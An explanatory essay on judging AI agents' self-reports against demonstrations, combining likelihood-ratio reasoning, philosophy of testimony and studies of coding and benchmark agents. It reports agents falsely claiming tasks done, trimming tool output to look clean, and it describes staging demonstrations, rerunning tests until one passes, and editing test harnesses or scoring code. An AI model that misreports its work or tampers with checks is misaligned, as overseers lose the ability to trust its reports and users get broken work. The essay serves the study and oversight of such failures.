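# Demonstration and Testimony as Evidence in the Oversight of AI Agents

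## What a report shows and what a demonstration shows

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. People use agents to write software, answer customers and fill in forms. When an agent stops, it usually produces a report, which is a written account of its own actions and results. The overseer is the person, organisation or program that must decide whether to accept the work. The overseer can accept the report as it stands or ask for a demonstration. A demonstration is an event or object that the overseer can observe and that would be different if the agent's claim were false, such as a test run, a working program or a changed database record. Demonstrations take time and can also mislead, so it is not obvious that an overseer should always ask for one.

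In a published series of tests on browser agents, one task was to log in to a practice website with a username and password. The site shows a "Login" link, which changes to "Logout" once the visitor has logged in. An agent running on the language model Llama-3.3-70B logged in and correctly noted that the "Logout" link was a sign of success. It then clicked the link, which logged it out and brought back the "Login" link. Its final report read: "Login link is present, indicating a successful login."

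The agent reported that it had logged in, but the browser was logged out. The tester's software detected this by checking the page after the agent stopped, as it did on every run, against a success condition that the tester had set beforehand and never showed to the agent. Nothing else gave any warning, and the run ended without an error message. The agent's report did include the observation "Login link is present", from which an overseer who knew the site could have concluded that the login had failed, but an overseer who skimmed ahead to the word "successful" would have accepted the work.

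The tester's software was part of a verification apparatus, which is everything that produces and records a demonstration: tests, test data, scoring code, logs, screenshots and the machine they run on. In software work the central part is often a test harness, which runs tests on a program and records which ones pass. The system running the agent keeps a transcript, separate from both, of the agent's messages, commands and tool outputs. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent can end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The agent's messages in the transcript are testimony, while the tool outputs come from the programs that the agent called. Anyone who read far enough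 in the transcript of the login run would have seen the click on "Logout".

### From statement to inspection

The difference between a report and a demonstration is one of degree. An overseer might receive any of six forms of evidence that the login worked, and they differ mainly in how much the agent is involved in producing and delivering the evidence.

| Form of evidence | In the login case | What can still be wrong |
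|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | "The login succeeded" | Anything in the statement |
| Statement with pasted output | The same sentence plus a line of page text | The agent may have invented the text, trimmed it or misread it |
| Screenshot | An image of the page showing "Logout" | The page may have changed since, and the image leaves out stored data |
| Test run by the agent | A script looks for "Logout"; the agent starts it and passes on the result | The agent chose the script, the moment and the machine |
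| Test run by the overseer | The overseer's script loads the page after the agent has stopped | The script may look for the wrong thing |
| Direct inspection of the result | The overseer reads the site's own list of open sessions | The overseer may look up the wrong account |

Output that an agent pastes into a report can seem like direct observation even though the agent selected it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations between developers and coding agents, describes one such case. An agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for mistakes, and kept only the output lines containing "Checked". The one remaining line gave a count of files and the words "No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that Biome prints the same summary line alongside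 error messages.

Screenshots can mislead in a different way. *Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* (2026), a practitioner's guide, points out that a button can look right on the screen but save the wrong record, and recommends reading the stored state again after the click. Anthropic gives the example of WebArena, a set of browser tasks whose checks confirm in the shop's own system that an order went through, because a confirmation page can appear even if no order was placed.

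Two cases that Yang and colleagues collected show the benefit of having the overseer run the test. In one, a user asked an agent to repair a program that kept reporting missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. Each command in the agent's routine began with a comment, which caused the routine to discard it. In the other case, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done." The tests were real, but they could not detect that the agent had uploaded the work to the wrong repository. The user discovered the problem by looking at the pull request, the page where the project's maintainers would receive the change, and seeing that it still had conflicts.

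Financial auditors have long used a similar ordering. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, states that asking a company's staff is never sufficient evidence by itself, and that evidence the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. It also describes watching staff carry out a procedure, inspecting records and assets, and "reperformance", in which the auditor independently repeats the procedure. But it does not rank these methods, and it treats inspection as a source of evidence "of varying degrees of reliability". The ordering in the table above needs the same caution, because a well-targeted test that the agent ran can be better evidence than a poorly targeted one that the overseer ran.

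### The likelihood ratio

A more exact measure of strength is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Writing $E$ for the evidence and $C$ for the claim,

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

Evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the claim after seeing the evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio.

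In an invented example, an overseer checks 100 old tasks and finds that the agent finished 80, so the odds that a task is finished are 4 to 1. The agent wrote "done" on all 100. The probability of "done" is 1 whether or not the task is finished, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and reading "done" leaves the odds at 4 to 1. A report can therefore be true four times out of five and still give the overseer no information about whether a task is finished.

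Suppose another agent also has 80 successes and 20 failures but reports them more accurately, writing "done" on 76 of the successes and only 4 of the failures. Its "done" is 4.75 times as likely after a success as after a failure (0.95 divided by 0.20), which raises the odds of success to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. If a test passes all 80 finished tasks and one of the 20 unfinished ones, a pass is 20 times as likely for a finished task as for an unfinished one. A pass therefore raises the odds to 80 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%.

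Some real agents always write "done". In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined published runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, where an agent ends its work by writing a status of success or failure to a database. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail", whatever the outcome. (The models were old ones, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.) Advani set both designs aside because their status was uninformative. In another 2,078 runs, however, the same two designs stopped without writing any status. If they did this more often when a task was going badly, then the presence of a status was weak evidence of success, although the word "success" added no further evidence.

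The ratio also depends on how the task fails. In the browser tests, an agent running on the model Mistral Small never reported a failure in 80 ordinary runs, although most of those runs failed. When the tester cut the session off midway, which brought back the login page, the agent reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. Its claims of success were therefore good evidence that no obvious interruption had occurred, but no evidence against failures with no visible sign. An overseer who had measured the ratio only on interrupted sessions would have trusted this agent far too much.

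A high ratio does not by itself make the claim probable. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, asks experts to explain this, since confusing the strength of evidence with the probability of the claim is the prosecutor's fallacy. If the more discriminating agent finishes only one in five of a batch of hard tasks, the odds that it has finished a given task are 1 to 4 before any report. Its "done", with the same ratio of 4.75, raises them to about 1.2 to 1, a probability of 54%, so the overseer should still hesitate even though the report is as strong as before.

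Fenton, Berger and colleagues caution in *When 'neutral' evidence still has probative value* that a likelihood ratio of 1 guarantees that evidence is neutral only when each hypothesis is the negation of the other, as with "finished" and "not finished". "Finished" and "half finished" don't meet this condition, because the task may not have been started. Suppose an agent writes "done" on finished and half-finished tasks alike, but never on tasks it has not begun. A reader can't tell from the report whether the task is finished or half finished, but the report still makes "finished" more likely because it rules out the possibility that the agent never started.

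### How each kind of evidence fails

Someone who relies on testimony depends on the speaker's reliability and sincerity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. An agent's report can fail through error, when the agent gets the facts wrong, or through dishonesty, when the agent reports something it has worked out to be false. It can also fail through overstatement, when the agent has some real evidence but claims more than that evidence supports.

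Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports they sampled. In one case of error, an agent created four to-do files in a folder that held six, then reported a total of 14. In a case of overstatement, an agent rebuilt a plug-in and tested it with a mock client, a stand-in for the program that would load it. The plug-in started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it should start normally. The user tried it at once, and it hung. A mostly true account can also contain an overstatement. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, includes a complaint from a Reddit user who discovered that one of 15 files had never been updated, although the agent had reported that it had.

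Dishonesty is much harder to establish, because a false report and a contradicting record do not show why the report was false. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines a pattern that earlier researchers had named "upward deception", in which an agent that cannot do a task as instructed reports success anyway. The paper drops the word "deception" and tests whether the report claims completion that the record does not support, without judging intent. An agent that cannot open a file and uses another source instead passes the test if it discloses the swap. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that must move around and handle objects, has the same limit. Some models reported success after making no progress, which is consistent with both misjudging the situation and using the success report as a default way to end the episode. The login case looks like error, but the published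 record cannot exclude a habit of reporting success regardless of the outcome.

A false success is a report that a task is complete when the state of the system shows that it is not. Dishonesty, error and overstatement can all produce one. The cause hardly matters when deciding whether to accept or reject one piece of work, but it matters a great deal when choosing a demonstration. An agent that merely makes mistakes can often catch them by running a test itself, whereas a dishonest agent may also manipulate the test.

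The simplest way for a demonstration to fail is by testing the wrong thing. The mock-client run, on which the agent based its overstatement, was a real test, but not of what the user needed. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent uploaded a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version. It would have looked just as healthy whether or not the fix had gone live, so the health check had a ratio of about 1 for the claim that the fix was deployed. People make this mistake too. The tester behind the login case wrote a script to check whether a certain pattern distinguished the failed runs, and for a while took its perfect score as confirmation. But the script applied the label only to runs that had already failed, so it could only print 100%.

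A demonstration may also be staged, meaning that someone has arranged it to make the claim look true, whether or not it is. Suppose an overseer asks to see a program calculate a forecast, and the agent has written the program to display a figure prepared in advance. The overseer's screen and logs work properly and accurately record what the program displayed, but the program calculated no forecast. In tampering, the agent alters the tools used to check its work, for example by editing the test harness to record a pass for every test or by changing the test data to fit the program's wrong answers. Researchers and companies have reported real cases of both staging and tampering.

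Staging and tampering make this calculation especially unreliable. The test in the invented example had a ratio of 20 because only one unfinished task in 20 passed, but that rate came from tasks where nobody was trying to get past the test. If an agent can rewrite the scoring code and does so whenever it fails to finish a task, all 20 pass and the ratio drops to 1, however good the test was before.

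## Philosophical arguments about taking another's word

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, compared two ways of letting a man know that his wife is too familiar with someone else. One is to show him a photograph of the pair, and the other is to draw the same scene and show him the drawing. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he had found it by accident, so it hardly matters whether he realises that anyone wants to inform him. The drawing gives him reason to suspect his wife only if he does realise this, and not if he takes it for a doodle or an attempt at art.

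Grice used such cases to define meaning. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends it to produce a belief in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. The drawing fits this definition, but the photograph does not. An agent's "done" is like the drawing, because the overseer learns from it only by taking it as a statement about the task. A changed database record is like the photograph, because an overseer who found it without reading the agent's report would have the same reason to think the task was finished.

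Grice distinguished two senses of the word "mean". Spots on the skin mean measles only if the patient has measles. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, and they still mean this when the conductor is mistaken. A demonstration ought to work like the spots. But if the patient turns out to have some other illness, the spots never meant measles, although they looked the same to the doctor. An overseer who watches a test pass is in the doctor's position. The likelihood ratio is more useful here than Grice's first sense of "mean" because it allows for signs that usually, but not always, accompany the fact.

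In some of Grice's cases, people choose what to show. A father leaves the china that his daughter has broken lying around for his wife to see. Someone else leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect B. If the wife works out why the pieces are still there, she has as much reason as before to believe that the china is broken, because nobody can leave broken china lying around unless some china is broken. The pieces do not show who broke it, however. A detective who works out why the handkerchief is there has no case against B, because anyone who got hold of the handkerchief could have left it there.

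The philosopher Richard Moran argues that telling must be more than a kind of evidence. As part of this argument, he claims that a person who learns that someone left a footprint or a cigarette end to induce a belief will regard it as tainted. Peter Graham disagrees in his review of Moran's book *The Exchange of Words* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, because people can also produce evidence for each other's benefit. Graham's view fits AI agents better. An agent may deliberately save a full test log for its overseer, and this does not make the log weaker evidence. The log's value as evidence depends on whether the agent could have produced the same log if the program did not work.

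Selection can spoil evidence even when every item is genuine. Suppose that a program with an intermittent fault passes a test on 30% of runs, while a sound program always passes. If the overseer picks one run and sees a pass, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.3, or about 3.3. Now suppose that the agent runs the test up to ten times and hands over only the log of the first run that passes. A faulty program produces at least one pass in ten runs with probability

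$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97,$$

so the ratio falls to about 1.03. The log is as authentic as Grice's photograph. But to interpret it the overseer needs to know how many runs there were, and if only the agent can supply that number, the conclusion rests on the agent's word. The agent that kept only the "Checked" lines of a tool's output left its user in much the same position.

Grice's distinction therefore works for a single item but not for a selection. Whoever selects the items implies that nothing left out would change the conclusion, and the overseer has to trust that claim as the husband has to trust the drawing. Writers on photography make a related point about individual pictures. Hopkins, in *Factive Pictorial Experience*, describes the common thought that photographs can serve as evidence in court, whereas a drawing informs people much as a reliable person's word does. Catharine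 Abell adds that a particular photograph can lack evidential value, for instance if it is out of focus, and that a Vermeer painting may show easily overlooked features of a scene better than a photograph would.

### Trust from experience and trust by default

An overseer who has only the agent's word needs some reason to believe it. In *Of Miracles* (1748), Hume argued that such reasons come only from experience. People trust witnesses because they have observed that reports usually match the facts. Experience is also the only evidence that witnesses mostly remember well, incline towards the truth and feel shame when caught lying. Trust should therefore vary with the record. A hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other leave the matter doubtful, while a hundred against one give fairly strong assurance. Hume was wary of witnesses who contradict each other, have a stake in what they claim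 or insist too forcefully. He also held that testimony loses force as the reported event becomes more unusual, which resembles the role of prior odds in Bayes' theorem.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992) is the source of the standard objections to the view that trusting someone requires a track record checked without relying on testimony. Nobody has personally checked more than a tiny part of what other people have told them, and most attempts to check depend on more testimony. Someone who confirms Alice's story by asking Bill, for example, must then find out whether Bill is reliable. If trust required a record checked without testimony, hardly anyone could trust anyone. The objections apply less to an overseer of AI agents, who can have a simple program compare hundreds of reports with the resulting files or database records. They apply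 again if the overseer asks a second agent to grade the first agent's reports and a third to grade the second.

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, argued that people may rely on speakers until they find a reason for doubt, just as they may rely on their eyes without first proving them reliable. In Reid's view, God or nature has disposed people to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and has given them some sense of when a speaker is untrustworthy. Coady defends a modern version of this position. Critics answer that it permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what appears to be English, according to which hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the notebook, but also no reason to think that alien notebooks are accurate, and believing it seems irrational. An overseer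 with a new AI agent is in a similar position, because Reid's argument rests on human nature, which the agent may not share.

Tyler Burge's "Content Preservation" (1993) offers an argument that depends less on human nature. The hearer of an intelligible message may presume that it comes from a rational source, and may generally presume that a rational source presents truths. The hearer may therefore accept the message unless there is a stronger reason not to. But a rational speaker can have good reasons to mislead. Language models also make it less safe to presume that an intelligible message comes from a rational source. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model trained on text inherits the products of people's testimonial practice without inheriting a speaker's standing in it. It predicts that training preserves the general features of such a practice more consistently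 than it preserves where particular statements came from or the reasons for doubting them. On that account, an agent could write like a careful engineer without having made the checks the engineer would have made.

Burge has also defended the idea that a hearer takes over the speaker's grounds. Someone who accepts a theorem from a mathematician would then believe it on the strength of the mathematician's proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which two detectives each report that exactly one person stole the curry from a restaurant. One has evidence against Steph alone and the other against Seth alone. A hearer who knows only their conclusion seems to have good reason to believe there was a single thief, but the detectives' combined evidence doesn't support that. The same could happen with two agents that both report "exactly one function causes the crash"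 while blaming different functions. An overseer would miss this conflict by reading only the conclusion, but could find it by asking for each agent's grounds.

Elizabeth Fricker's "Against Gullibility" (1994) rejects both a general presumption in favour of testimony and the search for a general record of its reliability. Testimony is too varied for either, since a friend may be very reliable about their own taste in music and unreliable about politics. Fricker argues that the hearer should instead assess each speaker on each occasion, watching for signs of insincerity or incompetence. Critics object that a traveller is surely entitled to believe a stranger's directions to a hotel while knowing almost nothing about the stranger. Defenders reply that the traveller still knows something about the setting. Another objection, from social psychology, is that people are not very good at detecting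 false testimony.

That objection matters a great deal for AI agents. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, points out that nobody knows whether AI systems give the same signs of falsehood as people, and that users who unconsciously see a program as a person may apply the wrong filters to what it says. As the login case showed, an overseer who follows Fricker would do better to monitor the transcript than the tone of the report.

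### Reliable statements and responsible speakers

Lackey argues that people can learn from a reliable statement even if the speaker does not believe it. In her best-known example, a creationist teacher named Stella does not believe that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she has read the textbooks and teaches her pupils that they did. The pupils seem to gain knowledge from Stella although she lacks it herself. Philosophers who think that testimony can only pass knowledge on may answer that the textbook authors had the knowledge and Stella relayed it. Either way, her disbelief does not stop the pupils from learning. If the same holds for agents, an overseer can learn from a report without settling whether a language model believes anything, provided that the test results reliably determine what the report says.

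Lackey requires that the statement be reliable and that the hearer have some reason, independent of testimony, to rely on the speaker, though a weaker reason than Fricker demands. Critics suspect that such mixed views have the same problems as the views they combine. The practical problem for an overseer is that a statement may be perfectly reliable even when the overseer has no way to find out.

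In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran argues that testimony has special value because the speaker offers an assurance and takes responsibility for the truth of what is said. Graham's review gives the example of a man who gets up from the couch and heads for the fridge, obviously to fetch another beer. Anyone watching has evidence that there is beer in the fridge. If he tells a guest that there is, the guest also has a right to complain if there is none. Hinchman's *Telling As Inviting To Trust* (2005) similarly argues that a speaker who invites trust takes on some responsibility for the hearer's resulting belief, while a speaker who merely influences the evidence leaves the hearer responsible for it.

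Lackey's objection involves an eavesdropper, Evelyn, who knows your friend as well as you do and overhears the friend tell you that the ice cream shop is open. The friend gave Evelyn no assurance, but she seems to have just as much reason as you to believe it, so the assurance seems to add nothing. According to Graham, Moran can accept that Evelyn has the same reason. Only the police can enforce a speed limit, but other drivers can also use it to predict how fast people will drive. Similarly, the listener's right to complain gives everyone in earshot a reason to think that the speaker has good grounds.

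This reply defends the assurance by treating it as evidence. If a speaker stands to lose something by making a false statement, the statement is less likely to be false, whoever hears it. An agent cannot pay damages or lose a friend. A company that refunds every failed task loses money when the agent fails, so its guarantee can carry some weight even if the agent's own assurance carries none. How much weight depends on whether the company can prevent the errors and how often customers notice them.

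### Informants and instruments

Edward Craig, in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), distinguished informants from sources of information. A colleague who comes in and says that it is raining is an informant. A colleague who says nothing but has a soaking coat is a source of information, because an observer can infer from the coat that it is raining. Craig thought that the concept of knowledge grew out of the need to pick out good informants. An AI agent can be both at once. It may report that the installation went smoothly, while the overseer can infer from nine failed attempts in the transcript that something went wrong.

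In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) uses Craig's distinction to suggest that language models may pass on knowledge the way reliable clocks do. However, some animal signals fit neither of Craig's categories and might be a better comparison.

According to Iizuka's summary, Ernest Sosa sets two conditions for learning from an instrument. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, either from having seen it give good results or from other people's word. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller object that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so the reliability condition would rule out learning anything from a clock. Iizuka replies that someone who reads 1:55:06 on a clock normally concludes only that it is about 1:55.

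Iizuka then replaces reliability with stability, a constant relation between the output and the world. A clock that always runs ten minutes fast is stable, and its owner can tell the time from it. Iizuka also imagines a being who sees all colours reversed and says that the sky is yellow. A researcher who has studied this being can hear "yellow" and correctly conclude that the sky is blue. Another example is ChatGPT, which repeatedly mistranslated technical philosophical terms into Japanese. A user who had noticed the pattern could substitute the correct ones.

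An agent with consistent faults can be useful in the same way. If it always counts skipped tests as passed, an overseer who knows this can subtract them. But if an agent writes "done" whatever happens, the overseer can't learn from its report whether the task was finished, even if they understand the fault, just as nobody can learn the time from a stopped clock.

Readers may also reject some statements and keep others. In a simple model by Iizuka, 60% of a system's statements are true, and a reader believes 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. The share of the reader's resulting beliefs that are true is

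$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 0.93.$$

The reader's judgement here has a likelihood ratio of 9. Iizuka adds that only experiments can show how well people filter the output of AI systems.

### Whether AI output is testimony

Epistemologists usually hold that only people can testify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this view to three assumptions: a testifier must have intentions, must be open to praise and blame as a responsible thinker, and must be something others can trust in the full sense, so that it can betray them. Lackey emphasizes statements but still restricts testimony to persons. Fricker calls automated train announcements "fake testimony", although she accepts that passengers can learn the train times from them. Sanford Goldberg observes that when a computer gives false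 information, people blame the programmer or the user, not the computer.

Miller and Freiman (2018), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, proposed a compromise they call quasi-testimony. If an airport loudspeaker broadcasts the same announcement from an employee one day and a computer the next, passengers learn the same thing in the same way. Miller and Freiman still list four differences between machine and human assertion: machine assertion is not playful, it follows a script within a fixed context, its errors differ from human errors, and it comes from something without moral worth. The point about scripts no longer holds for language models, which move easily between subjects that nobody programmed them to discuss.

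Freiman's later paper replaces quasi-testimony with "AI-testimony" and sets three conditions for it. The output must state a proposition or allow the hearer to infer one. An AI system must have generated it, with no other person directly involved. Receiving it must feel much like receiving testimony from a human. A defibrillator's recorded instructions and a brother's text message that a phone reads aloud both fail the second condition. Responsibility for the truth of AI-testimony falls on the many people and institutions behind the system, and Freiman leaves open how they should share it.

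The third condition fits the overseer's problem badly because it describes how an agent's output strikes a reader, which has no bearing on whether the output is true. A paragraph of friendly prose would meet the condition more easily than a bare "success" that the same agent writes to a database, but both could come from the same process and be wrong equally often.

Almotahari denies that present-day language models can assert anything. In paradigm cases of assertion, he argues, a speaker passes on knowledge by cooperating with the hearer. Cooperation requires what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly. Within a joint undertaking, we owe this respect to anyone who has it for us. Almotahari holds that we owe language models no such respect, and infers that they have none for us and so cannot assert.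 The argument depends heavily on the premise that we owe them no such respect, which someone with a different view of the moral standing of AI systems would reject. It also allows that we can learn from models in some other way, as we do from a clock.

Weng Hong (2026) responds to Freiman in *How is "AI testimony" possible?* by defending "technological testimony". *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a master's thesis, argues against revising the concept of testimony and recommends treating an AI system as if it were a human testifier where that helps. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) maintains that people already treat AI output as testimony, because they adjust their trust by subject, difficulty and track record. But people also adjust their trust in thermometers, for instance at very low temperatures, so this habit alone doesn't show that they treat AI output as testimony.

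Asking what caused an agent's statement is more useful to an overseer than asking what to label it. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) examines language models' statements about their own consciousness. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the large body of text that the models first learned from, but frequent in the small set of example dialogues used later in training. Šekrst asks whether such a statement refers to the thing it seems to describe and whether that thing caused it. Overseers can ask the same about "all tests pass", which is evidence about the tests only if their output led the agent to write it.

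The other question is who is responsible for the report. According to *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026), a model's output may count as an assertion by proxy if a person authorises or adopts it, even if the model cannot assert anything. The paper distinguishes responsibility for a claim from grounds for believing it. A manager who signs off an agent's report accepts responsibility for it, but the signature gives no new reason to think the report is true.

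### A new agent and a familiar one

Suppose two agents each report "done" to an overseer. One is new, and nobody has ever checked its reports. The other is familiar. It has reported "done" 200 times on similar tasks, and checks of the results showed that 20 of those reports were false.

| Position | New agent | Familiar agent, wrong in 10% of its "done" reports |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | Withhold trust and start a record | Give "done" about 90% confidence on similar tasks |
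| Reid and Coady | Accept the report unless something counts against it, if the default extends to machines | The known errors are a reason for doubt, so the record replaces the default |
| Burge | Presume the report true, if the agent counts as a rational source | Weigh the presumption against the known errors |
| Fricker | Look for signs of trouble in this run | Use the record for this kind of task, and keep looking |
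| Lackey | Find some independent reason to rely on the report | The record is such a reason, if 90% is reliable enough |
| Moran | Find a person or company that answers for the report | Do the same, since a record makes nobody responsible |
| Sosa | Treat the agent as an untested instrument | Rely on it within its measured error |

The positions differ little about the familiar agent. Even a follower of Reid stops believing testimony by default when there is evidence of error, such as the 20 false reports. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether 90% is enough for the resulting belief to count as knowledge, and an overseer can usually leave that open. Whether 90% is enough to act on depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

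They disagree much more about the new agent. Hume and Sosa give the better advice here, because the arguments for default trust rely on features of human speakers that nobody has shown the agent to have. Their advice is also easier to follow than it was for Hume's readers, who could not quickly collect 200 reports from one witness. But a short record proves little, because an agent that is wrong 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting its first 20 reports right.

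A new agent may also come with a record that someone else compiled. On Sosa's account, a user can learn from others that an instrument is reliable, so an overseer could start from the developer's published error rate. That means taking the developer's word. Hume warned about witnesses with an interest in what they affirm, and a company selling an agent has such an interest. An independent tester's figures avoid that problem, but they may come from easier tasks.

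An overseer's familiarity with an agent can also become outdated. The 200 checked reports came from one version of the agent doing one kind of work. If the developer replaces the underlying language model, or the overseer moves the agent from fixing small faults to rewriting a payment system, the 90% figure no longer applies to the agent's new reports, and the overseer needs to check a fresh sample.

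## How often agents' reports are wrong in logs and benchmark runs

In the summer of 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a user who gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, 80 files to review and repair. The agent reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full write-up, but it had opened only 11. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, recounts this case and OpenAI's 2025 admission that its coding agent Codex sometimes claimed to have completed impossible tasks, such as changing code that did not exist.

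Stories like these prove that false reports happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people seldom pass on stories about true reports. Measuring the rate requires checking a sample of reports from ordinary work, or running agents on benchmark tasks where software can compare the result with a known answer.

### Errors in reports from real coding work

Yang and colleagues checked agents' reports from ordinary work, using a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. They picked 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, which gave them 435 reports. One author compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool outputs, and another verified the judgements. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went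 beyond what the records established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

The 37% figure (162 reports) therefore covers both false claims and claims that may have been true but that the agent had no basis for making. Of the 162 reports, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. The rate per claim is lower. Reports contained about six checkable claims on average, and the study's accuracy figures for its automated detector imply that roughly 480 of 2,356 claims, or one in five, were unfaithful.

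Yang and colleagues studied the kinds of errors agents make using a different collection, in which a user had challenged each claim and the agent had then conceded the point. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated the agent's success. Much smaller shares misdescribed an observation, gave a faulty technical explanation, or credited work to the wrong place or version. In some cases of overstated success, the agent had done real work. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every serious finding, but the page still requested 100 results at a time. Another updated a form, passed a build and reported "All changes are in place", although it had not touched the page's separate editing controls.

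The figure of 69.3% depends on what users notice. A failed repair soon causes trouble, but users may never notice a wrong explanation of a repair that works. Overstated success probably makes up a smaller share of all errors than of the errors users challenged.

Two cases from the first section of this report look worse in the full record. In one, the agent said "Done" after 225 tests passed. When the user questioned this, the agent uploaded the work again to the branch name it expected, but the pull request still did not change. The agent then discovered that the pull request followed a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project. It uploaded the work there and made its only check of what the user had asked for, confirming that the pull request now contained the change without conflicts.

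In the other case, the agent reported "deployed and healthy", but the health result showed the older version of the service. A reader of the full output could have rejected the claim immediately. Later checks found that the new build had not started. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which describes a system for running coding agents in production, lists a similar recurring failure, in which the agent declares success after a deployment service returns a code that means only that it has accepted the request.

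After a user challenged a claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of agent time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than 32. These times exclude the user's reading and typing. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, though some of that dissatisfaction was surely with the broken software rather than the agent's report.

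It is harder to say whether false reports are becoming more common. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118, and in 22.6% of them the agent had misreported its own work. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per user message fell, but the share involving misreporting rose.

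False reports can become less frequent even while their share of developers' objections rises, if the total number of objections falls. In a hypothetical example, if objections fell from 10 to 6 per 100 messages while the share about misreporting rose from 20% to 25%, misreports would fall from 2 to 1.5 per 100 messages. The change in the kind of sessions also matters, because misreporting made up a larger share of problems in command-line tools than in code editors, and command-line sessions became more common towards the end of the period. Within each type of session, the rise in misreporting's share was not statistically significant.

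Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code and confident completion more than accurate reporting, which is harder to measure. The trend fits that explanation, but it would also appear if agents' reporting had stayed the same and only their code had improved.

### What a "done" is worth

Coding logs seldom show whether the whole task succeeded, so they can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio for "done", but benchmark runs can. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models on tau2-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer and a program compares the final state of the system with the correct one. In one failed run, an airline agent told the customer that it had updated the reservation and processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of either.

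Advani sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. A run counted as a false success if the message included phrases such as "successfully" or "all set", as an honest failure if it included phrases such as "I cannot", and as ambiguous if it included both kinds or neither. Human labels agreed with this sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

In the retail tasks, 3,134 runs succeeded and 895 failed, so the odds of success before reading any report were about 3.5 to 1, a probability of 78%. Of the failures, 47% ended in a claim of success. The study does not give the corresponding figure for successful runs, but suppose that all of them ended in such a claim. The likelihood ratio of "done" is then

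$$\frac{P(\text{done} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{done} \mid \text{failure})} = \frac{1}{0.47} \approx 2.1,$$

which raises the odds to about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. The same calculation for all three domains gives very different results:

| Domain | Successful runs | Failures that ended in a claim of success | Likelihood ratio of "done" | Probability of success before and after "done" |
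|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,404 of 1,797 | 45% | 2.2 | 78%, then 89% |
| Retail | 3,134 of 4,029 | 47% | 2.1 | 78%, then 88% |
| Telecom | 3,608 of 4,050 | 3% | 29 | 89%, then over 99% |

An overseer who accepted every report of "done" would accept an unfinished task about one time in 8 in retail and about one time in 240 in telecom.

The assumption about successful runs makes little difference here. If only 90% of those runs ended in a claim of success, the retail figure would drop from 88% to 87%. The ambiguous messages matter more: if a reader counted them all as claims of success, the ratio would fall to 1.4 in retail and below 5 in telecom, and the probability of success after "done" would be 83% in retail and 97% in telecom.

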